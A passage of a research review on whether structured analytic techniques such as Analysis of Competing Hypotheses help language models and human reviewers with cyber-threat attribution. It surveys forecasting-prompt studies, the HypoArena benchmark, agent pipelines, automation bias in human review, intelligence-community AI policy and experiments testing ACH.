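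They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets .25. The four models averaged between .208 and .227, only slightly better.

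| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −.011 | no |
| List pros and cons | −.009 | no |
| Premortem | −.008 | no |
| Simulated debate | −.003 | no |
| Beware of overconfidence | .000 | no |
| Bayesian reasoning | +.030 | yes |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +.033 | yes |

Only two instructions had a significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse, by enough to remove most of the models' lead over always forecasting 50%. Judging by its name, the "propose, evaluate, select" prompt is the closest of the 38 to ACH. The Bayesian prompt pushed forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. The models also had to supply the probabilities for Bayes' rule themselves.

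In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved accuracy. This is the kind of experiment GSSR had in mind, and the result is discouraging. However, the models were from 2024 and are much weaker than today's. Each prompt was also a short addition to a question, with no case file to analyse, whereas ACH is a procedure for working through evidence.

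### HypoArena

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested newer models on real case material. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from six fields. To make each case, they had a model take an expert-written document, such as a scientific paper or an accident report, and remove the conclusions but keep the facts. The tested models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. For example, if a case described sudden server errors and included some incomplete logs, a good answer might suggest a memory leak and say what in the logs points to it. Human experts checked 60 of the cases and passed 92% of those 60.

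None of the six fields is cyber attribution. The closest are IT failures, with 146 reports, and accidents, with 103 official investigations, mostly of transport and chemical accidents. Investigations in both fields also start from fragmentary technical evidence, but they don't have to account for an attacker planting clues to incriminate someone else.

Zhong and colleagues tested 15 models in two modes. In the baseline mode, the model read the case and answered directly. In the agent mode, it could choose from 12 structured techniques and apply several in sequence, passing the results of each to the next. The techniques included ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem and a chronology. The experiment tested whether access to a set of techniques helps, so it cannot isolate the effect of ACH.

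Because most cases have no single correct answer, Zhong and colleagues ranked the answers by comparing them in pairs. Another model, seed-2.0-pro, read the case and two anonymous answers, then gave one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever answer came first. The criteria included how well the facts of the case supported the hypotheses, how insightful they were and, where a model could submit several, how much they differed.

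Zhong and colleagues then turned the verdicts into ratings, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. In the basic model, each competitor has a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The ratings start from 1500 and look much like chess ratings.

The techniques had little overall effect on the 15 models' ratings. Nine models gained and six lost, and the median change was a gain of about 6 points, which is practically nothing. The extremes were Kimi K2.5, the weakest model in the baseline mode, which gained 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, which lost 58. If the scale is the same as in chess, a gain of 88 points means that a model using the techniques would win about 62% of comparisons against itself without them. A model's strength had almost no relation to the effect of the techniques. The rank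 correlation was −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that the weakest models always gained most.

The change in rating differs between fields, which the averages don't show. The table gives the change for seven of the models, with finance, IT and accidents in one column and the three sciences in another.

| Model | All six fields | Finance, IT, accidents | Biomedicine, machine learning, social science |
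|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | +72 | −34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +11 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +24 | −11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | −21 | −35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −34 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −15 | −101 |

With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models did better on cases from finance, IT and accidents, but 12 did worse on science cases. One likely reason is that the science cases required a single hypothesis, while the others allowed several. Techniques for producing and comparing alternatives help less when the model must discard all but one. Attribution is more like an accident investigation because it also allows several hypotheses, so the results from finance, IT and accidents are more relevant to it. Those results are the best evidence so far for letting models use the techniques.

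### Losing hypotheses along the way

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work and noticed a problem they call candidate compression. In several cases, particularly in the agent mode, the techniques produced a number of plausible explanations, but the model submitted only a few. This is a serious failure for ACH, because the reader is meant to see the rejected hypotheses too. If a model raises "someone imitating Lazarus" in its third stage and drops it in its fifth, the reader can't tell from the draft that it was ever considered.

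A small experiment with an older model supports the same conclusion. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot, for which the answer key listed 15 hypotheses. When they simply asked for hypotheses, GPT-4 covered ten of them but only six of the relevant facts, none in full detail. When they led it through the analysis step by step, it covered nine facts but only three hypotheses. The steps were not those of ACH, and one exercise proves little, but covering more facts and fewer hypotheses is a problem for a technique meant to keep alternatives under consideration.

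A developer could reduce candidate compression with ordinary software that stores every hypothesis from the first stage and rejects any draft that does not give a probability for each. HypoArena's pipeline let the model choose which hypotheses to keep, so its results may understate what a stricter design could achieve.

### What the ratings measure

The ratings come from a model judging other models' work, so Zhong and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 1,500 pairs of answers. The two rankings agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was nearly perfect in finance (0.97) but much weaker in biomedicine (0.53). The experts also covered social science, but not IT failures or accidents, the two fields closest to attribution.

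A second model judge produced a similar ranking, although it agreed with the first on only about two-thirds of individual pairs. It compared only baseline answers, so the measured gains and losses from the techniques depend on the first judge alone, and a change of 6 points could easily reflect that judge's preferences.

This kind of judge scores answers on how well argued they are and how useful they would be to an investigator. Such answers help at the start of an investigation, but even a perfect judge of this kind would not measure whether they are true, because a well-argued attribution can still name the wrong group. Zhong and colleagues entered a set of hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents, without identifying the source to the judge. The set ranked eighth out of 31 entries, behind seven from models that had not seen the experts' conclusions.

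For the financial cases, Zhong and colleagues also published the judge's scores from 1 to 5 on each criterion, including grounding in the facts of the case. With the techniques, 13 of the 15 models scored lower on grounding, although nine of those 13 rose in the head-to-head ratings. Kimi K2.5 fell from 4.52 to 3.66 on grounding while its finance rating rose by 207 points. Some of the other drops were tiny, and the judge gave nearly everything a high score. The two models that didn't score lower, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were among the three strongest in the test, so better models may be able to avoid the problem. But for most models, the extra stages of analysis seem to have made the answers more impressive and less grounded in the evidence.

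### Dimyanoglu's team of agents

This was also the main failure in an experiment much closer to threat intelligence. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes a weekend project to build a complete team of analysts from AI agents. Like Roberts, Dimyanoglu started from the complaint that private companies rarely have time for structured analysis, but he automated the whole process, from the customer's first question to the finished report.

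An interviewer agent asks the customer what decision the report should inform, then turns the request into one main question and several smaller ones. A collection planner decides what information would answer these questions and chooses from a database of trusted sources, each scored for reliability. The planner must not rely too heavily on any one source. A collector then fetches the material and copies it word for word, without interpreting it. If the chosen sources have nothing, the collector may search the open internet but must mark the results as unverified.

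To limit bias, Dimyanoglu has the planner send the collector a description of what to look for but not the question behind it, so that the collector can't favour material that supports a particular answer. The reliability scores stay attached to the information through to the final analysis.

The next agent, a coordinator, decides which techniques suit the problem. Each technique has its own analyst agent, although it is doubtful whether several such agents amount to several independent analysts. The analysts work through a ten-step loop that starts with a broad list of scenarios and includes trying to refute them, weighing the evidence and checking assumptions. They can exchange messages and ask the collector for more information if they find a gap. Finally, a reporter agent writes up the result for the customer, putting the main judgement first and keeping it short enough to read in 30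 seconds.

Dimyanoglu tested the system on a question about Taiwan. The system went through the steps of the analysis, but the actors and targets in its report came from the model's training data instead of the material that the collector had gathered.

The safeguards were sensible, but they controlled only what the collector passed on, not what the model had learned in training. Human analysts also bring background knowledge, and names from old reports may be correct. But a customer who asks what is happening now could get a summary of what was happening when the model's training ended, with a list of recent sources attached. The report would look well researched, and the record of ten careful steps would make the mistake harder to suspect. This is a clear case of a wider problem, which is that a model's written steps may not show what produced its answer.

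It is fair to conclude from Dimyanoglu's result that this system failed, but too early to conclude that all such systems will. He cautions that he tried only one question, used a small model, and had not refined the prompts. A stronger model would probably stay closer to its sources, as the two exceptions in HypoArena's financial cases suggest. HypoArena, which appeared the following month, used much more capable models but gave them the case material directly, so it didn't test whether a model can collect evidence and then keep to it.

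### Tying the table to its sources

A developer can also make ungrounded claims easier to catch. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that first extracts claims and evidence from a set of documents and records where each came from. Nobody can alter this extracted material during the analysis. The model can then propose links between evidence and conclusions, and mark whether each item supports or contradicts rival claims. In a demonstration on an intelligence problem, the system revealed evidence that wasn't diagnostic.

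The model would have no document to cite for an actor that appeared only in its training data, so a reviewer could spot the gap at once. This check wouldn't stop the model from misreading a real source, but it would probably have exposed the problem with the Taiwan report.

In GroundWork, however, the model's proposals enter the argument only when a person accepts them, and that person can overrule the model's ratings. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and looked mainly at how they worked with it. Reading every proposal carefully takes up some of the time that the model saved. If the person accepts them all unread, the process is effectively the same as Dimyanoglu's design.

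## The case for keeping the techniques with human reviewers

GroundWork's main safeguard is the person who accepts or rejects the model's proposals. Some intelligence professionals would build the whole process around that person. They see the techniques as a discipline for whoever signs the assessment, because the signatory has to defend it to a minister or customer and answer for it if it is wrong. If the model fills in the matrix, the signatory can approve a well-argued judgement without thinking it through.

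### How a model can frame the question

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, focuses mostly on what happens before there is a draft to review. Her note appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are her own, not agency policy.

She argues that earlier technology mainly changed what went into analysis, such as the amount of data and the speed of processing, while people still did the reasoning. A generative model takes part in the reasoning, starting when the analyst is still deciding what the problem is and which explanations to consider, and it can influence every later stage.

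Suppose an analyst asks a model who attacked the shipping company in the earlier example, and the model suggests three foreign intelligence services. The analyst may compare the three carefully in a full ACH matrix, and get every cell right, without ever considering that criminals could be responsible.

Pfaff warns that analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative and, under time pressure, may accept it uncritically. She adds that junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgement, and that all analysts may drift towards the most common interpretation. These predictions are reasonable, but she does not test them. She also supports her claim that AI cannot think by observing that a language model, when prompted, will produce text stating that it cannot generate new knowledge. This is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself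 comes from the same training as the rest of its output, but her recommendations don't depend on this argument.

She makes five recommendations. Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts. Agencies should require devil's advocacy, structured techniques and other forms of dissent that keep human thinking at the centre. They should use several models alongside human judgement to avoid pushing everyone towards the same answer. They should train analysts in AI's limitations. They should also keep audit logs and review what went wrong when an AI-derived judgement proves mistaken.

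### Who owns the judgement

In 2024 McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst, proposed that ODNI add a paragraph to ICD 203 saying that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and must be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limited the rule to judgements because software already sorts and filters so much material that analysts can't always know where AI was involved.

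ODNI does not appear to have adopted the paragraph. The published amendments to its *ICD 203 Analytic Standards* (2015) concern annual training and the office of the analytic ombuds, and in July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still dated the standard 2015.

Part of McMahon's idea did enter policy by another route. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis derived from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

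ICD 505's accountability requirement is weaker than McMahon's rule because it does not require the analyst to have reached the judgement independently. An analyst can meet it by reading a draft they were free to reject, finding it convincing and signing it. ICD 505 also largely exempts AI that is free to the public and that the agencies have not modified, so it barely covers an analyst who uses an ordinary free chatbot.

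Other rules are still developing. Federal News Network reports that a separate standard tells intelligence officers how to cite AI-generated reporting. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) describes further standards being prepared, mainly to speed up adoption. A Senate Intelligence Committee bill (2026) has one section on improving AI standards and another on clearly labelling AI outputs, but the second covers only targeting. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief credits ICD 505 with starting to close the gap and argues that analytic standards should cover the prompts analysts used and why they chose a particular model.

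Private companies can write their own rules. Feedly, which sells threat-intelligence software, offers a template called *Responsible AI Integration Guidelines for CTI Teams*. The template has analysts read the primary sources before they finalise an assessment, requires them to be able to trace any key judgement about attribution to verified sources, and makes a human the final arbiter.

### Reviewing a draft

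In the shipping case, before opening the draft, a careful reviewer would read the case file, or a sample if it is too large, and write down the plausible culprits with rough probabilities: perhaps 40% for Group N, 30% for Group R imitating N, 20% for criminals and 10% for someone else.

The order matters because once you have read a fluent draft, it is hard to think of what it left out. Doctors who train students have a similar worry. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve immediate diagnoses, but warns that the convenience may also lead students to generate fewer hypotheses themselves.

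The reviewer then opens the draft and traces each claim to its source. McMahon says that, to make this possible, an AI tool has to provide, among other things, citations to the original documents, quotation marks around their exact words and a clear separation of facts from characterisations. In his example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy, it is a fact that the suspect ran traffic lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, while "drove evasively" is an interpretation. In a cyber case, the draft might say "Moscow office hours" where the log shows commands between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC. The reviewer should restore the times, because they fit Istanbul and Nairobi just as well.

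The reviewer next does a key assumptions check. The draft may be based on the assumptions that only N has the shared code, that the vendor reached its conclusion independently and that the company's logs are complete. The reviewer verifies the ones that the judgement depends on most.

The reviewer only then compares the draft's conclusion with their own. If the draft gives N 77% and the reviewer gave N 40%, they look for the evidence that explains the gap and record whether it changed their mind. Agreement also needs care. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) points out that people examine an output less closely when it matches what they expected. The reviewer and the model may also agree because both have drawn on the same published threat reports, which would make their agreement a form of circular reporting.

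### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

All this assumes that reviewers can stay skeptical of a confidently worded AI draft. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer might therefore accept an invented source in a draft or overlook a missing hypothesis.

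The most alarming figures come from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

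However, a mammogram rating is a single number, and the radiologists had no sources to check, while an analyst can check a draft against the case file. But checking takes effort, especially for attribution, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Language models produce the same bias in their users. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

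The best evidence on the other side comes from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that busy professionals don't simply paste in a model's output, but it does not show that they would notice its mistakes, as a reviewer must.

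People can also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same kind of task. If models become better than their reviewers at some parts of attribution, a reviewer who insists on an independent judgement could make the assessment worse. Defenders of human review can reply that somebody still has to be accountable, but that does not show that review improves accuracy.

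### Explanations and trust

One possible remedy is to have the model explain its answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

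Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The share of wrong answers each group accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
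|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable, since overall accuracy rose with every kind of explanation. But the one-sided argument and the full reasoning raised accuracy by making people accept more answers of all kinds, including wrong ones. In attribution, where accepting a wrong answer can mean accusing the wrong government, presenting arguments for and against looks like the best option. Its advantage is tentative, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance.

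These participants had no way to check an answer, but those in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) did. They vetted AI-generated answers, some with known errors, using either the full source document, a tool that retrieved the most relevant passages from it, or a model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the passages, they did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. They also worked fast with the explanations, but relied on them too heavily and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

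An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers, though the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to Palod and colleagues' summary, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

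Some results are more encouraging. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, and a model's explanations improved their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%, as one would expect if the explanations were mostly right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a rule from earlier research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This may explain why the findings differ. A reviewer can check a quoted log entry in seconds but has nothing comparable to look up when checking a paragraph about the attackers' motives.

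### Does a tidy matrix help the reviewer?

None of these experiments used an ACH matrix, so its effect on a reviewer can only be inferred. A matrix may help because it shows the evidence against the preferred hypothesis as well as the evidence for it, similar to the arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment. It also divides a long argument into small claims that someone can check separately.

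A finished matrix is a long, orderly explanation from the model. Its ratings look like measurements, but each is the model's judgment. Few reviewers will check every cell, and those who try may focus so hard on the ratings that they miss the absence of a column. A complete model-written matrix with no links to the sources would therefore probably make review worse.

A better design would give the reviewer the rows, with the source passage beside each, and leave the ratings blank. The reviewer would first add any missing hypotheses and then rate the five or six items that matter most. The software would reveal the model's ratings and highlight the disagreements only after the reviewer had finished. With six items and four hypotheses, the reviewer would have 24 cells to fill in, which is manageable.

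### What defenders propose

Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an easy answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the effect seems to depend on the details of the step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such steps for people checking AI-written plans and drafts, and only some of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant.

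Pfaff and McMahon both recommend training, but it has less support than one might expect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that a short explanation of how language models work did not significantly change how much people seeking health information trusted the models, or how confident they were in deciding when to rely on them. A proper course for analysts could do better. The paper on the diagnostic copilot mentions recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from a model when they also receive AI training.

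Labelling an assessment as AI-assisted could make readers more suspicious of the whole document without helping them find a bad source in it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments in which evaluators read identical academic texts and preferred the ones labelled as human work, even when the label was false.

Audit logs are more promising because they preserve what the finished text leaves out. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that analysts deliver a searchable record of their work, including the alternative hypotheses they considered and the source biases they weighed. A reviewer could use it to find a hypothesis that the model raised early and then dropped. However, the log is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, since hardly anyone will read all of it for a routine report.

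### The cost in time

The serious objection to human review is that AI can now produce drafts faster than people can review them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* observes that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for validation and approval. Managers will want to shorten the wait. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. Edmondson, writing from inside naval intelligence, warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* that systems that reward speed and readability gradually make restraint harder to sustain.

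Suppose a company's models produce 60 drafts a week and a proper review takes three hours. Reviewing them all would take 180 hours a week, the work of nearly five full-time analysts. Defenders suggest reviewing a sample instead. If the company has time to review ten drafts, chosen at random, and six of the 60 contain a serious error, there is a 68% chance that the sample includes at least one of the six. That helps the company discover that the system has a problem, but on average five of the six bad drafts still reach customers unreviewed, even if reviewers catch every error in the drafts they read. They will miss some, and the company could find out how many by planting known errors in a few drafts, as the experimenters did.

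Sampling therefore suits routine work, such as summaries of known malware, where mistakes are easy to correct. An assessment that names a government or leads a customer to shut down part of its network needs a full review every time. If reviewers still can't keep up with these assessments, the company can have its models generate fewer drafts.

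## The case for replacing the techniques with scoring and statistics

The two approaches described so far both assume that the techniques work, and differ over who should apply them. Several researchers who study human judgement doubt that assumption, including David Mandel of Defence Research and Development Canada, Mandeep Dhami of Middlesex University, the decision analyst Christopher Karvetski, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. These researchers argue that intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques because they sounded sensible, and that later experiments have not supported them.

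Critics of structured analytic techniques would rather have analysts state probabilities as numbers, then use arithmetic to correct and combine them. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, by Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, recommends adjusting forecasts to remove known biases, selecting and training analysts better, and exploring the use of numerical probabilities wherever feasible. Much of this is easier with a language model than with people, because a company can ask a model the same question fifty times.

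### Techniques that sounded sensible

Supporters of the techniques have mostly relied on what Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson call face validity, the idea that a technique is reasonable to use if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed.

The agencies had hardly evaluated the techniques, so Artner and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, read 63 intelligence reports: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on four selected topics. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique, most often a set of alternative scenarios. None mentioned ACH, although analysts may have used it early on without saying so.

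The 18 reports considered a wider range of outcomes than the others and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements. This is mildly encouraging, but a report built around alternative scenarios necessarily considers several outcomes. Most of the scenario papers in one part of the sample also did not explain where their scenarios came from. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the 63 reports turned out to be right.

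### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, took part during a training course. Half learned ACH before the task and had to use all eight of its steps. The others did the task before their ACH training and could use any method.

The task was to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts also had 12 clues about him, such as his age, languages and clothing, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The scenario included a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to consider whether he was lying.

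Given these figures, the correct answer by Bayes' rule is that the man is 46% likely to be Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda, provided that the clues are independent within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues measured each analyst's error as the average gap between these four probabilities and the analyst's own.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
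| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | .29 | .24 |
| Correlation between the clues' rated and actual usefulness | .68 | .17 |

The ACH group had larger errors and less coherent probabilities, but with so few analysts both differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. A large benefit from ACH on this task is therefore very unlikely, though the experiment does not prove that ACH makes judgements worse.

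ACH clearly helped the analysts recognise which clues were useful. But the ACH users who were best at this were no more accurate than other ACH users, whereas in the other group, the analysts who were best at it were also more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that tallying only the evidence against each hypothesis is the cause, partly because the tally's ratings are so coarse.

They also show that the tally depends on each analyst's scoring habits. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, which gives it −5, and that three items count more strongly against B. The first analyst gives −2 readily and scores B at −6, so A looks more likely. The second gives −2 twice and −1 once, so B ties with A at −5. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and scores B at −3, so B looks more likely.

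Neither group did well. Someone who ignored all the clues and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points. The main problem was that the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100%. Yet when the same analysts judged the chances that the man came from a friendly tribe and from a hostile one, the two figures added up to nearly 100% on average. People can apparently make two probabilities add up to about 100%, but when there are four they tend to judge each one separately and set it too high.

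### What the analysts actually did

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their results help explain the first set of results but are not an independent test.

Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained analysts did. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently across clues. Nine ACH users chose the correct tribe, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer.

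The ACH users were also much less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. Three did, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. ACH has no step for starting probabilities, which determined the answer in this case. Without the sizes, Bayes' rule gives the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, so the smallest tribe comes first. An investigator makes the same mistake by blaming an obscure hacking group whose methods fit the evidence slightly better than those of a group that attacks similar companies every month.

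A defender of ACH could fairly object that these analysts had only half a day of training and did not use the method as Heuer designed it. Software could enforce every step, but that might not have made these analysts more accurate. Most of them skipped the step of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, which is the hardest part of ACH to justify.

### Vague evidence and repeated evidence

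Real cases rarely come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on evidence more like that in an intelligence file. The participants, 227 Canadian university graduates who were not analysts, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, with a result such as "likely a street artist", and tips from two informants graded with the Admiralty code. Beforehand, the participants wrote down the probability they attached to each term and grade, so the researchers could compare their later answers with what those numbers implied.

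ACH gave no advantage on any measure. In both groups, the probabilities of the two hypotheses added up to more than 100%. Both groups also gave estimates too close to 50%. Applying Bayes' rule to their own numbers would have put their estimates an average of 33 percentage points away from 50%, but they were 13 points away.

Each case also had a mirror image in which the same evidence pointed the other way, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. The ACH users' answers differed from a perfect swap by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. This casts some doubt on the common belief that a written procedure at least makes analysts more consistent.

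Many ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A tip that was as likely to be false as true still affected their ratings about 30% as much as a perfectly reliable one. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three such tips could balance one excellent source. In a cyber case, three anonymous posts might cancel out the victim's server logs. The other group did not fill in a matrix for comparison, so ACH may not have caused this error. Because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

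Repeated evidence causes a related problem. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. As Karvetski and Mandel describe the results, ACH users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see. The second of two such clues adds nothing, like the news article in the shipping case that repeated the vendor's report. But an ACH matrix gives the second clue its own row, and users seem to have copied the ratings from the row above.

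ACH has no step for merging the two rows, and apparently noticing that they match is not enough. Anyone using ACH to check AI-generated drafts would need to remove duplicates before filling in the matrix.

### The bias that ACH was meant to prevent

Heuer mainly wanted to stop analysts from favouring the explanation they already believe (confirmation bias). A technique could do that without making people noticeably more accurate on one puzzle about tribes.

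The best result for ACH comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), an experiment that Lehner and colleagues published in a journal in 2008. The 24 participants worked for a research corporation, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*: a crew member had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or someone had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

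Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Among people with no intelligence experience, the correlation was .77 without ACH and .19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was .18 without ACH and .30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH seems to have reduced the beginners' bias to about the level the experienced analysts showed without it.

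The result could matter to a security company with many junior staff, but it depends on just 12 beginners. The cause of the explosion is still disputed, so nobody could check whether the less biased participants were closer to the truth. ACH also showed no sign of making people more willing to abandon the explanation they first preferred.

Later experiments with more people have been less favourable. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose six of 24 questions to ask about it. Half the questions could bring out evidence against the suspect and half could help clear him. Students with and without ACH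 instruction preferred the questions that could clear him, so there was no bias for ACH to correct. The students taught ACH also failed to apply it properly.

Intelligence analysts may not need much correction either. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had to choose between two hypotheses, 41 weighed the evidence for and against each, and only 12 relied on supporting evidence alone. The layout of the ACH table may even be unhelpful. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses were in the rows than when in the columns, where Heuer put them.

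### How defenders of the techniques reply

Defenders often object that the tasks are artificial, because analysts seldom receive a complete list of hypotheses and a table of exact percentages. Mandel and Dhami reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their reply is convincing for the matrix and the tally, especially since the graffiti experiment used vaguer evidence and also found no benefit.

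It is less convincing for the rest of ACH. The tribe experiment supplied all four hypotheses and ruled out deception. In the Olympic Destroyer case, the hard part was thinking of "someone imitating Lazarus" and then checking whether the best clue was forged. Those are Heuer's first and sixth steps, and the experiment barely tested whether they help. ACH may well help analysts think of more hypotheses or discover more forgeries, but nobody has shown that it does.

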